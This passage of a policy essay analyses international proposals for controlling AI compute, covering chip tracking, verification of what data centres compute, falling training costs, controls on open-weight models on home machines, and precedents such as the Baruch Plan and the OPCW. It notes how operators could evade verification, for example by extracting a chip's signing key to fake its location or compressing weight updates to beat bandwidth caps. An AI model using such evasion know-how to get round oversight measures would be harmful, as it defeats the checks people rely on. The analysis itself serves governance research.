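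After 2030, the United States and China would no longer let large companies train new open-weight models, but nobody would search for old copies. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though perhaps not a large one. The newest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion. The ban would be fairly simple to enforce as long as training a leading model requires a licensed data centre. It would need China's cooperation, because so many of the leading developers are Chinese.

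### From the factory to an inspected data centre

Suppose TSMC makes a chip to NVIDIA's design and Google buys it for a new data centre. Under Plan A, the factory must register with its government and submit to inspections. The United States and China both take part in audits to check that it sends chips only to licensed customers. If the auditors know how many chips leave the factory, they can later ask where each one went.

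Google also has to register and accept inspections. It needs further permission to resell the chip, so the record of ownership continues after the first sale. Otherwise, smugglers could set up a respectable company to buy chips and pass them on.

When the chip reaches the data centre, inspectors can compare it with the delivery records. Between visits, they could check its location remotely. The chip would contain a secret key for signing messages, and a server in a known place would send it a query and time the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. However, anyone who extracted the key could use another device to send the replies while the chip was moved to a secret facility.

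The data centre must have its own registration and show that it is very secure against cyberattacks. If it trains models, Google must enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database. Google must also be able to prove that the computers are running the code it claims. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would instead start by establishing whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

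At most of these steps, the authority would check physical objects against paperwork, as customs officers and nuclear inspectors have done for decades. The last step, checking what the chips are used for, is new. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one that helps students with homework, and they look identical while doing either.

### How inspectors could tell what the chips are doing

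Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching a device called a network tap to every cable that carries data between a group of chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anybody altered the data. The operator keeps the data, and an auditor can later select some of the traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. If the data don't match the hash, the operator has tampered with them.

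A working paper on MIRI's website, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a larger system built around such taps. Trusted computers would repeat some of the recorded work to check whether the results match. To prevent evasion and leaks, the operator would also cut the facility off from outside networks, account for its resources and regularly wipe the chips' memory.

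Auditors would need to repeat only a small share of the work. If they check one computation in a thousand at random, an operator who runs 1,000 forbidden computations has about a 37% chance of escaping detection. With 5,000, the chance is below 1%. The authority would also have to limit the size of each computation, or an operator could fit a lot of forbidden training into a few large ones.

Repeating a computation shows that the operator reported it correctly, but somebody still has to decide whether it was training. The simplest solution is to list approved models and programs and treat anything else as a violation. This would work better for companies that only run finished models than for those that keep changing their software.

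Another approach is to make secret training impractically slow by limiting how fast data can move between racks, the cabinets that hold AI chips. During training, racks constantly send each other large updates to the model's weights. Answering users' questions takes much less traffic between racks. If inspectors limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take more than a day to send.

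Developers already have ways around such a limit. The makers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. If this worked as well for a model with a trillion weights, the limit might slow training by a factor of only ten or so. Regular memory wipes would help by erasing any progress a rack had made in secret. But in a first test, the company Amodo Design apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

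Inspections could also expose secrets. An inspecting country would want to supply the computers that repeat the work, since it could not trust the operator's machines. The operator would then have to let a rival's computers handle its models and its customers' messages. Engineers could limit how much data leaves those computers. At a thousand bits a second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak. But a valuable new algorithm might fit on a page and leak in under a minute.

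One possible answer from cryptography is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing its contents. At present, producing such a proof for an AI model can take over a million times as long as the computation itself. Auditors might still be able to use these proofs if they asked for very few.

### How soon verification could be ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study, Harack (2025) finds workable approaches to verifying international AI agreements and argues that early research would make them cheaper and less of a security risk. He is more pessimistic about mobile devices containing AI, especially weapons, where detailed regulation faces severe political difficulties. A rule that works for data centres may therefore be useless for military drones.

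Alexander says the technology for monitoring whitesites would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations that are developing it, so he knows the field but is hardly neutral. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says Plan A's own assessment is less hopeful. According to him, it concedes that many essential systems do not exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection, leaks and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Both accounts could be right if a determined government programme would need one to two years and present efforts fall short of that. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

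To verify an agreement, governments can already read sales records, look for large users of electricity and send people to count chips. Scher and colleagues say that remote checks on chips are at an early stage, so inspectors would initially need continuous physical access. Methods for reliably monitoring what thousands of chips are computing, without exposing their owners' secrets, still need development and realistic tests. If the two countries signed an agreement tomorrow, they could find and count most of the chips, but to be sure that nobody was misusing them, they would have to rely on crude measures such as switching many of them off.

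Even with good technology, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks uses this history to argue that reducing doubt about compliance with an AI agreement would require more intrusive checks, which would reveal more secrets.

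Alexander calls Plan A "trustless", meaning that neither side could gain by cheating, however hard it tried. Friedman objects that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, as well as the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find. His criticism seems like the right standard for judging the plan, because technology can reduce how much the two countries have to take on trust, but somebody still has to build the devices and interpret the results.

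### Chip rules already in force

Governments do not start from nothing. The export rules behind the Fable order also cover advanced chips, and Alexander says that the Trump administration introduced further requirements in January 2026. By his account, chipmakers must now:

- check the identity of their customers, as banks do;
- prove that those customers check the identity of their own customers;
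- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model they train on the chips without informing the US government;
- certify the physical security of the places where their customers' customers keep the chips;
- send chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they are no more powerful than the chipmaker reported.

If Alexander describes the third requirement correctly, a developer that trains an open-weight model on these chips must tell the US government before publishing the weights.

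Alexander's view that these rules go a substantial part of the way to Plan A seems too strong. He says they belonged to a plan to sell certain chips to China, which suggests that they apply only to those exports. They mostly require companies to collect and certify information. They would not locate the chips that people already own, show anyone what a data centre is computing or let a foreign government turn it off.

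He also compares Plan A's chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. He expects Plan A would move the chip industry from about average to near the top in how heavily governments regulate it, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. The comparison fairly answers people who think any registration of chips amounts to tyranny. It is less helpful on the plan's unusual parts, because American drug factories don't have to admit Chinese inspectors, and the Chinese government cannot stop their production.

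### What the plans would leave running

Neither plan attempts all five kinds of shutdown.

| What might stop | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitored from 10²² | Allowed in inspected data centres, up to a rising ceiling |
| Publication of weights | Few powerful new models to publish, because of the training ban | Large companies may not train new open-weight models after 2030 |
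| Hosting | Allowed, with monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed in inspected data centres |
| Commercial use | Existing models stay available | Existing and approved new models stay available |
| Private use | No search for existing copies | No search for existing copies |

Both plans restrain new development and leave most existing copies alone. MIRI's plan would not monitor clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have about 1.3 terabytes, enough to hold all but the very biggest Chinese releases of 2026 if they are compressed to four bits per weight. A business or criminal group with half a million dollars could therefore buy an unmonitored cluster and run almost any of today's open-weight models.

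This is a reasonable compromise if the danger lies in future models, but it would do nothing about a model that turned out to be dangerous after its developer had published the weights. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before that happens, because governments would otherwise have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They are not sure anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

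## What would it take to control AI on ordinary computers?

The boundary between work that needs a data centre and work a home computer can do moves every year. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a model that only a large company can afford to train today may later be within reach of a small firm, and eventually a hobbyist. Both plans would leave home computers alone, so it matters how long that can last.

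### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 900 units of compute to train today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the saving probably comes from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

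The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is also one of the lowest. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.

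MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. For each of several levels of ability, it lists the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them, and measures how fast the compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year. An average weighted toward the levels the analyst trusted most was about 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected a drop of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

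These ranges are so wide because few developers disclose how much compute they used, and a few odd cases can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes direct comparisons that give rates from 2 to 400 times a year, but it describes the method as quite unreliable. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The Epoch AI essay gives a subjective best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

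The most important complication for home computers is that the compute savings from better methods may depend on how much compute a developer has. An earlier estimate put the total saving from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods, and at small scales they could account for a factor of less than 100, or under 1.6 times a year. Most of the difference came from the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. It was 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

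If this holds generally, big companies have gained most from the progress, and hobbyists should expect to gain less. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below what a modern graphics card can do in a year, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training. They are a good reason to doubt the highest estimates for home users, but they don't show that a low estimate is right.

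### When could one graphics card train today's frontier model?

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the level above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. A good home graphics card might do 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year of running continuously. Training the model therefore takes roughly 33,000 times as much computation as the card can do in a year. If the computation required falls by a factor of r each year, the card could do the training in a year after log(33,000) / log(r) years.

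| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until one card could train the model in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 26 |
| 3 times | 9.5 |
| 6 times | 5.8 |
| 10 times | 4.5 |
| 16 times | 3.8 |
| 60 times | 2.5 |

The calculation counts only arithmetic, but a home user would run out of memory first. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while a compressed model can run on half a byte per weight. A widely used rule of thumb suggests using 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a model with about 5 billion weights. Training that model with the common method would take about 80 gigabytes of memory, two and a half times what a top gaming card holds. Slower methods need less memory, so this limit would delay a home user but not stop one for good.

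The estimate also leaves out factors that would shorten the wait. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the yearly fall in the price of chip performance at 30%. If home cards kept pace with that, the 9.5-year wait at the threefold rate would fall to about seven years. Alternatively, a hundred cards working together without any loss of performance would cut the 9.5 years to just over five.

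Nobody knows whether the trend will last. Some of the past savings came from distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Home users can distill only if they have a strong model, so a ban on publishing new weights would slow home training too.

Even in the fastest case, the hobbyist would have to wait several years for a model as good as today's best. That delay only postpones the problem if a model that helps novices make a pandemic virus is dangerous regardless of what else exists. But if the danger is that somebody gets ahead of everyone else, an old model on a home computer is fairly harmless.

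### What if people pool their machines?

An authority would have to worry about groups of computers before single ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a sceptic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". He argues that to govern it as a general capability, governments would need total control of the world's distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. The review calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if training across many sites keeps improving. Rahman's May 2026 MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that limits on cluster size are not enough by themselves and proposes stricter registration.

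Mueller's argument covers computing in general, including phones and laptops, but Plan A's numbers for these are more reassuring. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. Small chips are much less useful for this than their raw speed suggests, because they have little memory and communicate slowly. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips in different places. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting a tenth of the world's computers, but not doing it secretly.

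That percentage would shrink as algorithms improved. Suppose the world has six billion phones and computers, and training a particular model initially takes 5% to 10% of them. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model after five years would take 1.2 to 2.5 million machines. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take 40,000 to 80,000. An organiser would still find it hard to keep a million participants quiet, but criminals have secretly taken over tens of thousands of computers many times, usually to send spam or attack websites.

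Plan A could also speed this up by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models, so that many firms in several countries could build comparable ones. Anyone with a pool of home computers could read the same research. MIRI's agreement would instead restrict such research. Publication is easier to defend if most savings in computing power are available only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, because it would then help data centres much more than hobbyists.

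The plan treats growth in consumer hardware as a risk. If production seemed on track to reach about twice its current level, governments might introduce a cap-and-trade system, in which manufacturers buy and sell a limited number of permits. They might also require chips that cannot train AI, or exempt such chips from the cap. Alexander says that at current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, or earlier if AI caused an economic boom. He stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but buyers would effectively pay a tax until manufacturers had redesigned the chips.

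### What could an authority do about copies that already exist?

A chip redesigned so that it can't train new models might still run existing ones. Suppose a model is already on a million home computers when researchers discover that it can do something terrible. Governments could respond with measures that come closer and closer to the individual user.

| Measure | Who has to cooperate | What it can reach | Rights at stake |
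|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | Model-sharing sites and the governments over them | New downloads from well-known sites | Freedom to publish |
| Network filtering | Internet providers in every country | Downloads from known sources | Freedom to receive information, private communication |
| Penalties for possession | Police, prosecutors and courts | People who are caught or deterred | Free expression, proportionate punishment |
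| Locked hardware | Makers of chips and operating systems | New machines | Control over one's own property |
| Scanning of devices | Makers of operating systems, such as Apple and Microsoft | Machines that run the scanner | Privacy, freedom from search without suspicion |
| Search of homes | Police, judges and often informers | Machines that officers find | Privacy of the home, silence under questioning |

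Governments have tried all of these against other kinds of digital file, so there is some evidence about how they turn out.

### Removing and blocking downloads

In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA became the first language model from a leading company to leak. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but people continued to share the model through a file-sharing network, and hobbyists were soon running versions on laptops. The notices probably reduced casual downloading but did not remove the copies people already had.

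Control efforts would most obviously start with Hugging Face today, since most people get open-weight models there. If Nvidia owned the site, one American firm would control the main library of open-weight models and make most of the chips that run them. The US government could then pressure the site more easily, because Nvidia depends on government permission for its exports. But Nvidia would also have a commercial reason to resist, since people who run their own models buy its graphics cards. Chinese sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, would be outside US control whoever owned Hugging Face.

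The record companies' campaign against music sharing began with the same kind of target. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers, but it kept a central list of who had what. American courts ruled against it, and it shut down in 2001. Its users moved to services without a central list. Courts closed some of those too, including LimeWire in 2010, but by then closing a company could no longer end file-sharing.

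Rights holders next asked internet providers to block the traffic. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against SABAM, a Belgian music rights society that wanted a provider to filter everything its customers sent and received, at the provider's own expense and without a time limit. The court held that this would not fairly balance copyright against the provider's freedom to do business and the customers' rights to data protection and information. Courts did allow orders to block particular websites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) found that when British courts ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay alone, use of legal services did not increase, but it did after later orders blocked 19 and then 53 sites.

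So filtering can change what most people do. Alexander makes a similar point about AI. He says the United States keeps Americans away from foreign software by threatening foreign companies until they block American users, though in theory this would take something like China's national firewall. People can get around such blocks with a VPN, which hides where they are connecting from, but he suspects that only the technically skilled would bother, and they are also the people who can run open-weight models.

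That last point counts against blocking as a safety measure. Record companies benefit if most people stop copying songs, but an authority trying to prevent a catastrophe is concerned with the determined few. In the earlier example of a million capable people, reducing the yearly risk to 1% meant stopping 99% of the attempts.

American controls on encryption had the same weakness. Until the late 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, Netscape had to offer foreigners a version of its web browser with deliberately weakened encryption. In 1995 a French student decrypted a message from that version in about eight days, using 120 computers.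 The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

The controls did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, though anyone who really wanted it could get PGP. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export" keys, and that attackers could use them to break into supposedly secure connections.

Controls on publishing weights would raise the same free speech question as the encryption cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Weights are lists of numbers that no human can read in that way, so courts might treat them differently.

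### Making possession a crime

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America began suing individuals who shared music. It had sued about 35,000 people by December 2008, when it announced it would stop. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset fought her case and ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The targets included a 12-year-old girl and a woman who had died.

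Tens of millions of Americans were sharing music at the time, so perhaps one in a thousand was sued. Severe penalties for a few did not deter the rest very well. France threatened many more people with a milder penalty. Under a 2009 law, repeat offenders could lose their internet connection. The country's Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could order this, and courts are known to have done so only once, for 15 days, before the government abolished the penalty in 2013. Music piracy declined mainly after cheap legal services such as Spotify made it pointless for most people.

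AI might follow that pattern up to a point. If hosted models are cheap and much better than forbidden ones, most people will have little reason to keep a forbidden one. The remaining users would include people who want privacy, object on principle, or want help with something that hosted models refuse to do. An authority would care most about the last group, who would also have the best reason to stay hidden.

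Governments could also punish possession much more harshly than record companies could. Democracies already do this for child sexual abuse images, which nearly everyone agrees are harmful. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that a state could not punish someone for having obscene material at home, but it made an exception for child abuse images in 1990. In February 2025 the British government proposed extending this approach to software, with up to five years in prison for possessing an AI tool designed to make such images.

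The British proposal covers tools with one criminal purpose. General models are a harder case because the same file can help a student learn chemistry or an attacker make a poison. A ban would criminalize many people who had downloaded a legal product for ordinary reasons. An amnesty period would be fairer to them, but the people the authority was worried about would not come forward.

### Locking the hardware

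A lock built into the machine would block unapproved programs without anyone having to catch the user. Phones and game consoles already have such locks. An iPhone, for example, normally runs only programs that Apple has approved. A government could require a similar lock in every powerful graphics card.

AI is hard to tell apart from other work. Graphics, video editing, scientific simulation and AI all consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers, so a card that could not do this would be useless. Designers could make a card bad at training by limiting its memory or how fast it exchanges data with other cards. That would fit Plan A's purpose but do much less about existing copies, because a single card can run a small model on its own. To stop that, the card would have to detect forbidden weights or accept only approved ones, and somebody would have to maintain the list.

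In 2021, when people were buying up gaming graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, Nvidia sold versions that detected mining and slowed it to about half speed. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on most of the others. Ethereum mining was a single, well-known calculation, so it should have been much easier to recognise than AI.

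The Clipper chip is the best-known attempt by a government to build its own access into consumer devices. The Clinton administration announced it in 1993 as a way for Americans to encrypt their telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought phones with the chip, foreign customers had no reason to trust them, and the plan had failed within about three years.

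Clipper was voluntary, and people could buy better products instead. A mandatory lock would remove that choice, but it would still have to resist every owner with the time and skill to attack it, for as long as the machine lasted. It would not affect cards already sold, which can work for many years. To stop most copies of a dangerous model, a rule requiring the lock would have to take effect before the model appeared, so it would restrict everyone's computers before anyone could point to the model that justified it.

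### Scanning devices

If owners control what runs on their machines, an authority could try to inspect the machines from inside. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to its iCloud service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with a list of fingerprints of the known images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would look at the pictures and report the user.

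Apple had designed the system to reveal as little as possible about innocent people, and it targeted a crime that almost nobody defends. Within weeks, researchers had produced harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of other images. Security experts and civil liberties groups also warned that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political ones. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

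Governments have found it hard to impose scanning by law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that could have forced messaging services to look for abuse material, even in encrypted messages. After more than three years of argument, the member states agreed in November 2025 on a position without compulsory scanning. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator require such scanning, but ministers said it would use this power only once scanning was technically feasible.

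AI models would be easier to scan for than photos in some ways, because the files are large and there are fewer of them. However, hobbyists constantly modify and compress models, so a scanner that looked for exact matches would miss many versions, and one that accepted looser matches would produce more false alarms. If governments scanned two billion devices and the scanner wrongly flagged one in a million each year, they would have 2,000 innocent people to investigate. At one in ten thousand, they would have 200,000. Governments would also need a lock on the hardware, because people who run open-source operating systems could otherwise remove the scanner.

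The scanner would be a tempting target. It would run on nearly every computer with permission to read private files, and its operators could change its list remotely. A criminal or foreign spy who took it over would have the same access.

### Searching homes

Police could find computers that aren't connected to a network, but in the United States the Fourth Amendment generally requires them to have a warrant to search, based on specific evidence about a specific place. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under strong lamps, so they measured the heat coming from his house with a thermal camera. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that using the camera was itself a search and required a warrant. An authority therefore could not scan homes for the heat of busy computers without a warrant. The heat would also prove little, because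 someone playing a game uses the same graphics card at full power.

Police would usually need a tip or an online trace before they could get a warrant. When they found a computer, its storage might be encrypted. Britain can imprison people who refuse to hand over a key, but American courts disagree about whether forcing people to do so violates their right not to incriminate themselves.

The number of homes would also be a problem. Searching a million homes would take nearly three years at a thousand a day, and people could make new copies in minutes. Searches work well against a few suspects whom police already have reason to watch, but removing a popular file from every computer in a country would take surveillance much closer to Bostrom's panopticon, and every other country would have to do the same.

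### Is this like regulating medicines?

Alexander thinks talk of a surveillance state is badly exaggerated. He recalls a story, whose source he could not find, about a Washington insider who dealt with technology companies. The companies would protest that enforcing some rule would take a world dictatorship, and the insider would have to tell them that governments had regulated eggs, milk, or something similar that way for fifty years.

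His essay separates two harms of regulation. People lose what the government restricts, and enforcement can damage everyone else's freedom. The ban on cocaine, for example, led to police raids without warning, street searches and drug cartels. He doesn't expect much of this second harm from chip rules, because they apply to a few factories owned by large companies. He compares them to the controls on Xanax, which sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people who don't make or use the drug never notice the rules. He places Plan A's regulation of the chip industry at about the 95th percentile of strictness, but that figure is uncertain. In a footnote, he puts his own estimate at the 75th, a chip expert's at the 95th and Claude Fable's at the 97th.

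The comparison with Xanax is persuasive for factories and data centres, which have addresses, owners and accounts. But American drug law also regulates customers. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult, and someone who has the pills without a prescription can go to jail. The equivalent for AI would be to register graphics cards and make it a crime to possess model weights. Downloaded models are more like the cocaine in Alexander's example, because the authorities would have to pursue large numbers of private users. They are also harder to control than cocaine, because each user can copy them at no cost.

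Critics of Plan A often have that later stage in mind. Some computer hobbyists expect that home machines will eventually match today's data-centre hardware, and that governments will then lock them. They also predict that manufacturers will design chips to fall just below any legal limit, and that regulators will respond by widening the definition of an AI chip until it covers most computers. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, objects to the whole plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he says its proposals violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments". He accepts that the plan's aims are anti-authoritarian but thinks it would be profoundly authoritarian in practice.

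Mowshowitz replies that it is unreasonable to equate limits on compute with the worst governments of the twentieth century, and that Naam offers no alternative that would work if superintelligence is close. Mowshowitz and Alexander have the stronger argument about Plan A as it is now written. The plan does not involve searching anyone's computer, so it avoids the searches of private homes that the Fourth Amendment most clearly restricts. But the hobbyists have the stronger argument about what might come later. The plan already includes redesigned consumer chips as a fallback, and governments might want them within a few years if algorithms improve as fast as MIRI estimates. If the goal became eliminating models that people already had, Alexander's comparison would no longer apply.

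How soon that stage arrives, if it ever does, depends largely on how fast AI advances. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, writes in the same collection that Plan A's supporters and detractors hold incompatible views on this. He does not know which side is right, but suggests that they agree now on a set of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or a man-made super-pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear within a set time. Plan A takes a similar approach to home computers, leaving them alone unless production of consumer hardware doubles. Mowshowitz likes Buterin's idea in theory, but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it. He says governments and companies have already pressed ahead despite several developments that people once considered obvious warning signs.

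## Who would give the orders, and how would disputes be settled?

Mowshowitz questions who would make the agreement Buterin's idea depends on, and whether they would honour it. The same doubts apply to every international plan for controlling AI. An inspector who finds an undeclared data centre can only report it. Someone else has to decide whether it breaks the rules and how to respond, and governments care a great deal who that is, because the decision may one day concern a data centre of their own.

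Governments could divide this power in four basic ways.

| Form of command | Who can start a shutdown | Who can block it | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world body | The body's officials, or a majority of its members | Nobody, if members have no veto | The body closes its facilities and the other members punish it |
| A council of great powers | The council's members, acting together | Any one of them | Sanctions, loss of chips, perhaps an attack, unless a council member protects it |
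| A treaty that each state enforces at home | Each government, on its own territory | The same government | Protests and sanctions, and other states may leave the treaty |
| Mutual threats without a common body | Any state that can disable another's computers | Nobody, though fear of retaliation may deter | It loses its data centres |

Real proposals combine these forms. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments proposed rival systems for controlling nuclear energy, and much of their argument was about who could block the punishment of violators.

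### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Harry Truman, presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The Authority would have licensed and inspected safer activities, such as making isotopes for hospitals, and done its own research so that its staff would recognise a new route to a bomb.

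Most of this came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, had overseen that spring. The report argued that inspection alone could not be trusted, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If only the Authority could legally own such a plant, anyone else who built one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would then warn the others, which would still have plants on their own soil to fall back on.

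Baruch added punishment that no country could block. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, so a permanent member that secretly built a bomb could have prevented action against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission. Acheson thought removing the veto added little, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

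Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. States would promise not to make or use nuclear weapons, to destroy existing ones within three months and to punish violators under their own laws. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. It would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners before the United States gave up its bombs. The United States and its allies could expect to outvote it on any body without a veto. Stalin was also building a bomb, which he tested in 1949, so he might have turned down a milder offer too. The Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan never took effect.

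An agreement on AI would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan. The United States and China both have leading developers, so neither would be giving up something that only it had. The veto is as hard a problem as ever. Baruch saw that if one violation could be catastrophic, a treaty most needs strong enforcement, and a veto lets the violator block it. But a great power that doesn't want to lose its veto can refuse to sign.

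### How the United States removed a chief inspector

Powerful members can also put pressure on an international body without a formal veto. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that countries obey the ban on these weapons. The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became its first head in 1997, and the members unanimously re-elected him in 2000. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

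A motion of no confidence in José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, failed in its executive council in March 2002. The United States then called a special session of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. He had three years of his term left. In July 2003, when American troops were already in Iraq, an International Labour Organization tribunal that hears staff disputes from many international bodies ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. It held that international officials could not be independent if members could dismiss them for political reasons.

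People still dispute the American motive. Whatever it was, the organisation's rules did not protect Bustani at the time, and the legal remedy came over a year later. The head of an AI inspectorate would face similar pressure over much more valuable facilities.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft agreement would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues liken it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear inspections but has 35 members. The council would supervise a technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. It would appoint that body's director-general for four years and could recall them early.

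Both countries would have to agree before the council could act, and either could overrule the technical body. On paper, neither could do alone what the United States did to Bustani. But the council's members would fund the whole budget, so each could withhold its share. Each could also refuse to reappoint a director-general who had displeased it.

The draft makes it easy to stop a training run. Any run large enough to need approval would require written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either government could stop a project in France or India. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits for 30 days without asking the council first.

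Investigating a great power would be much harder. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the council could order a "challenge inspection", and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

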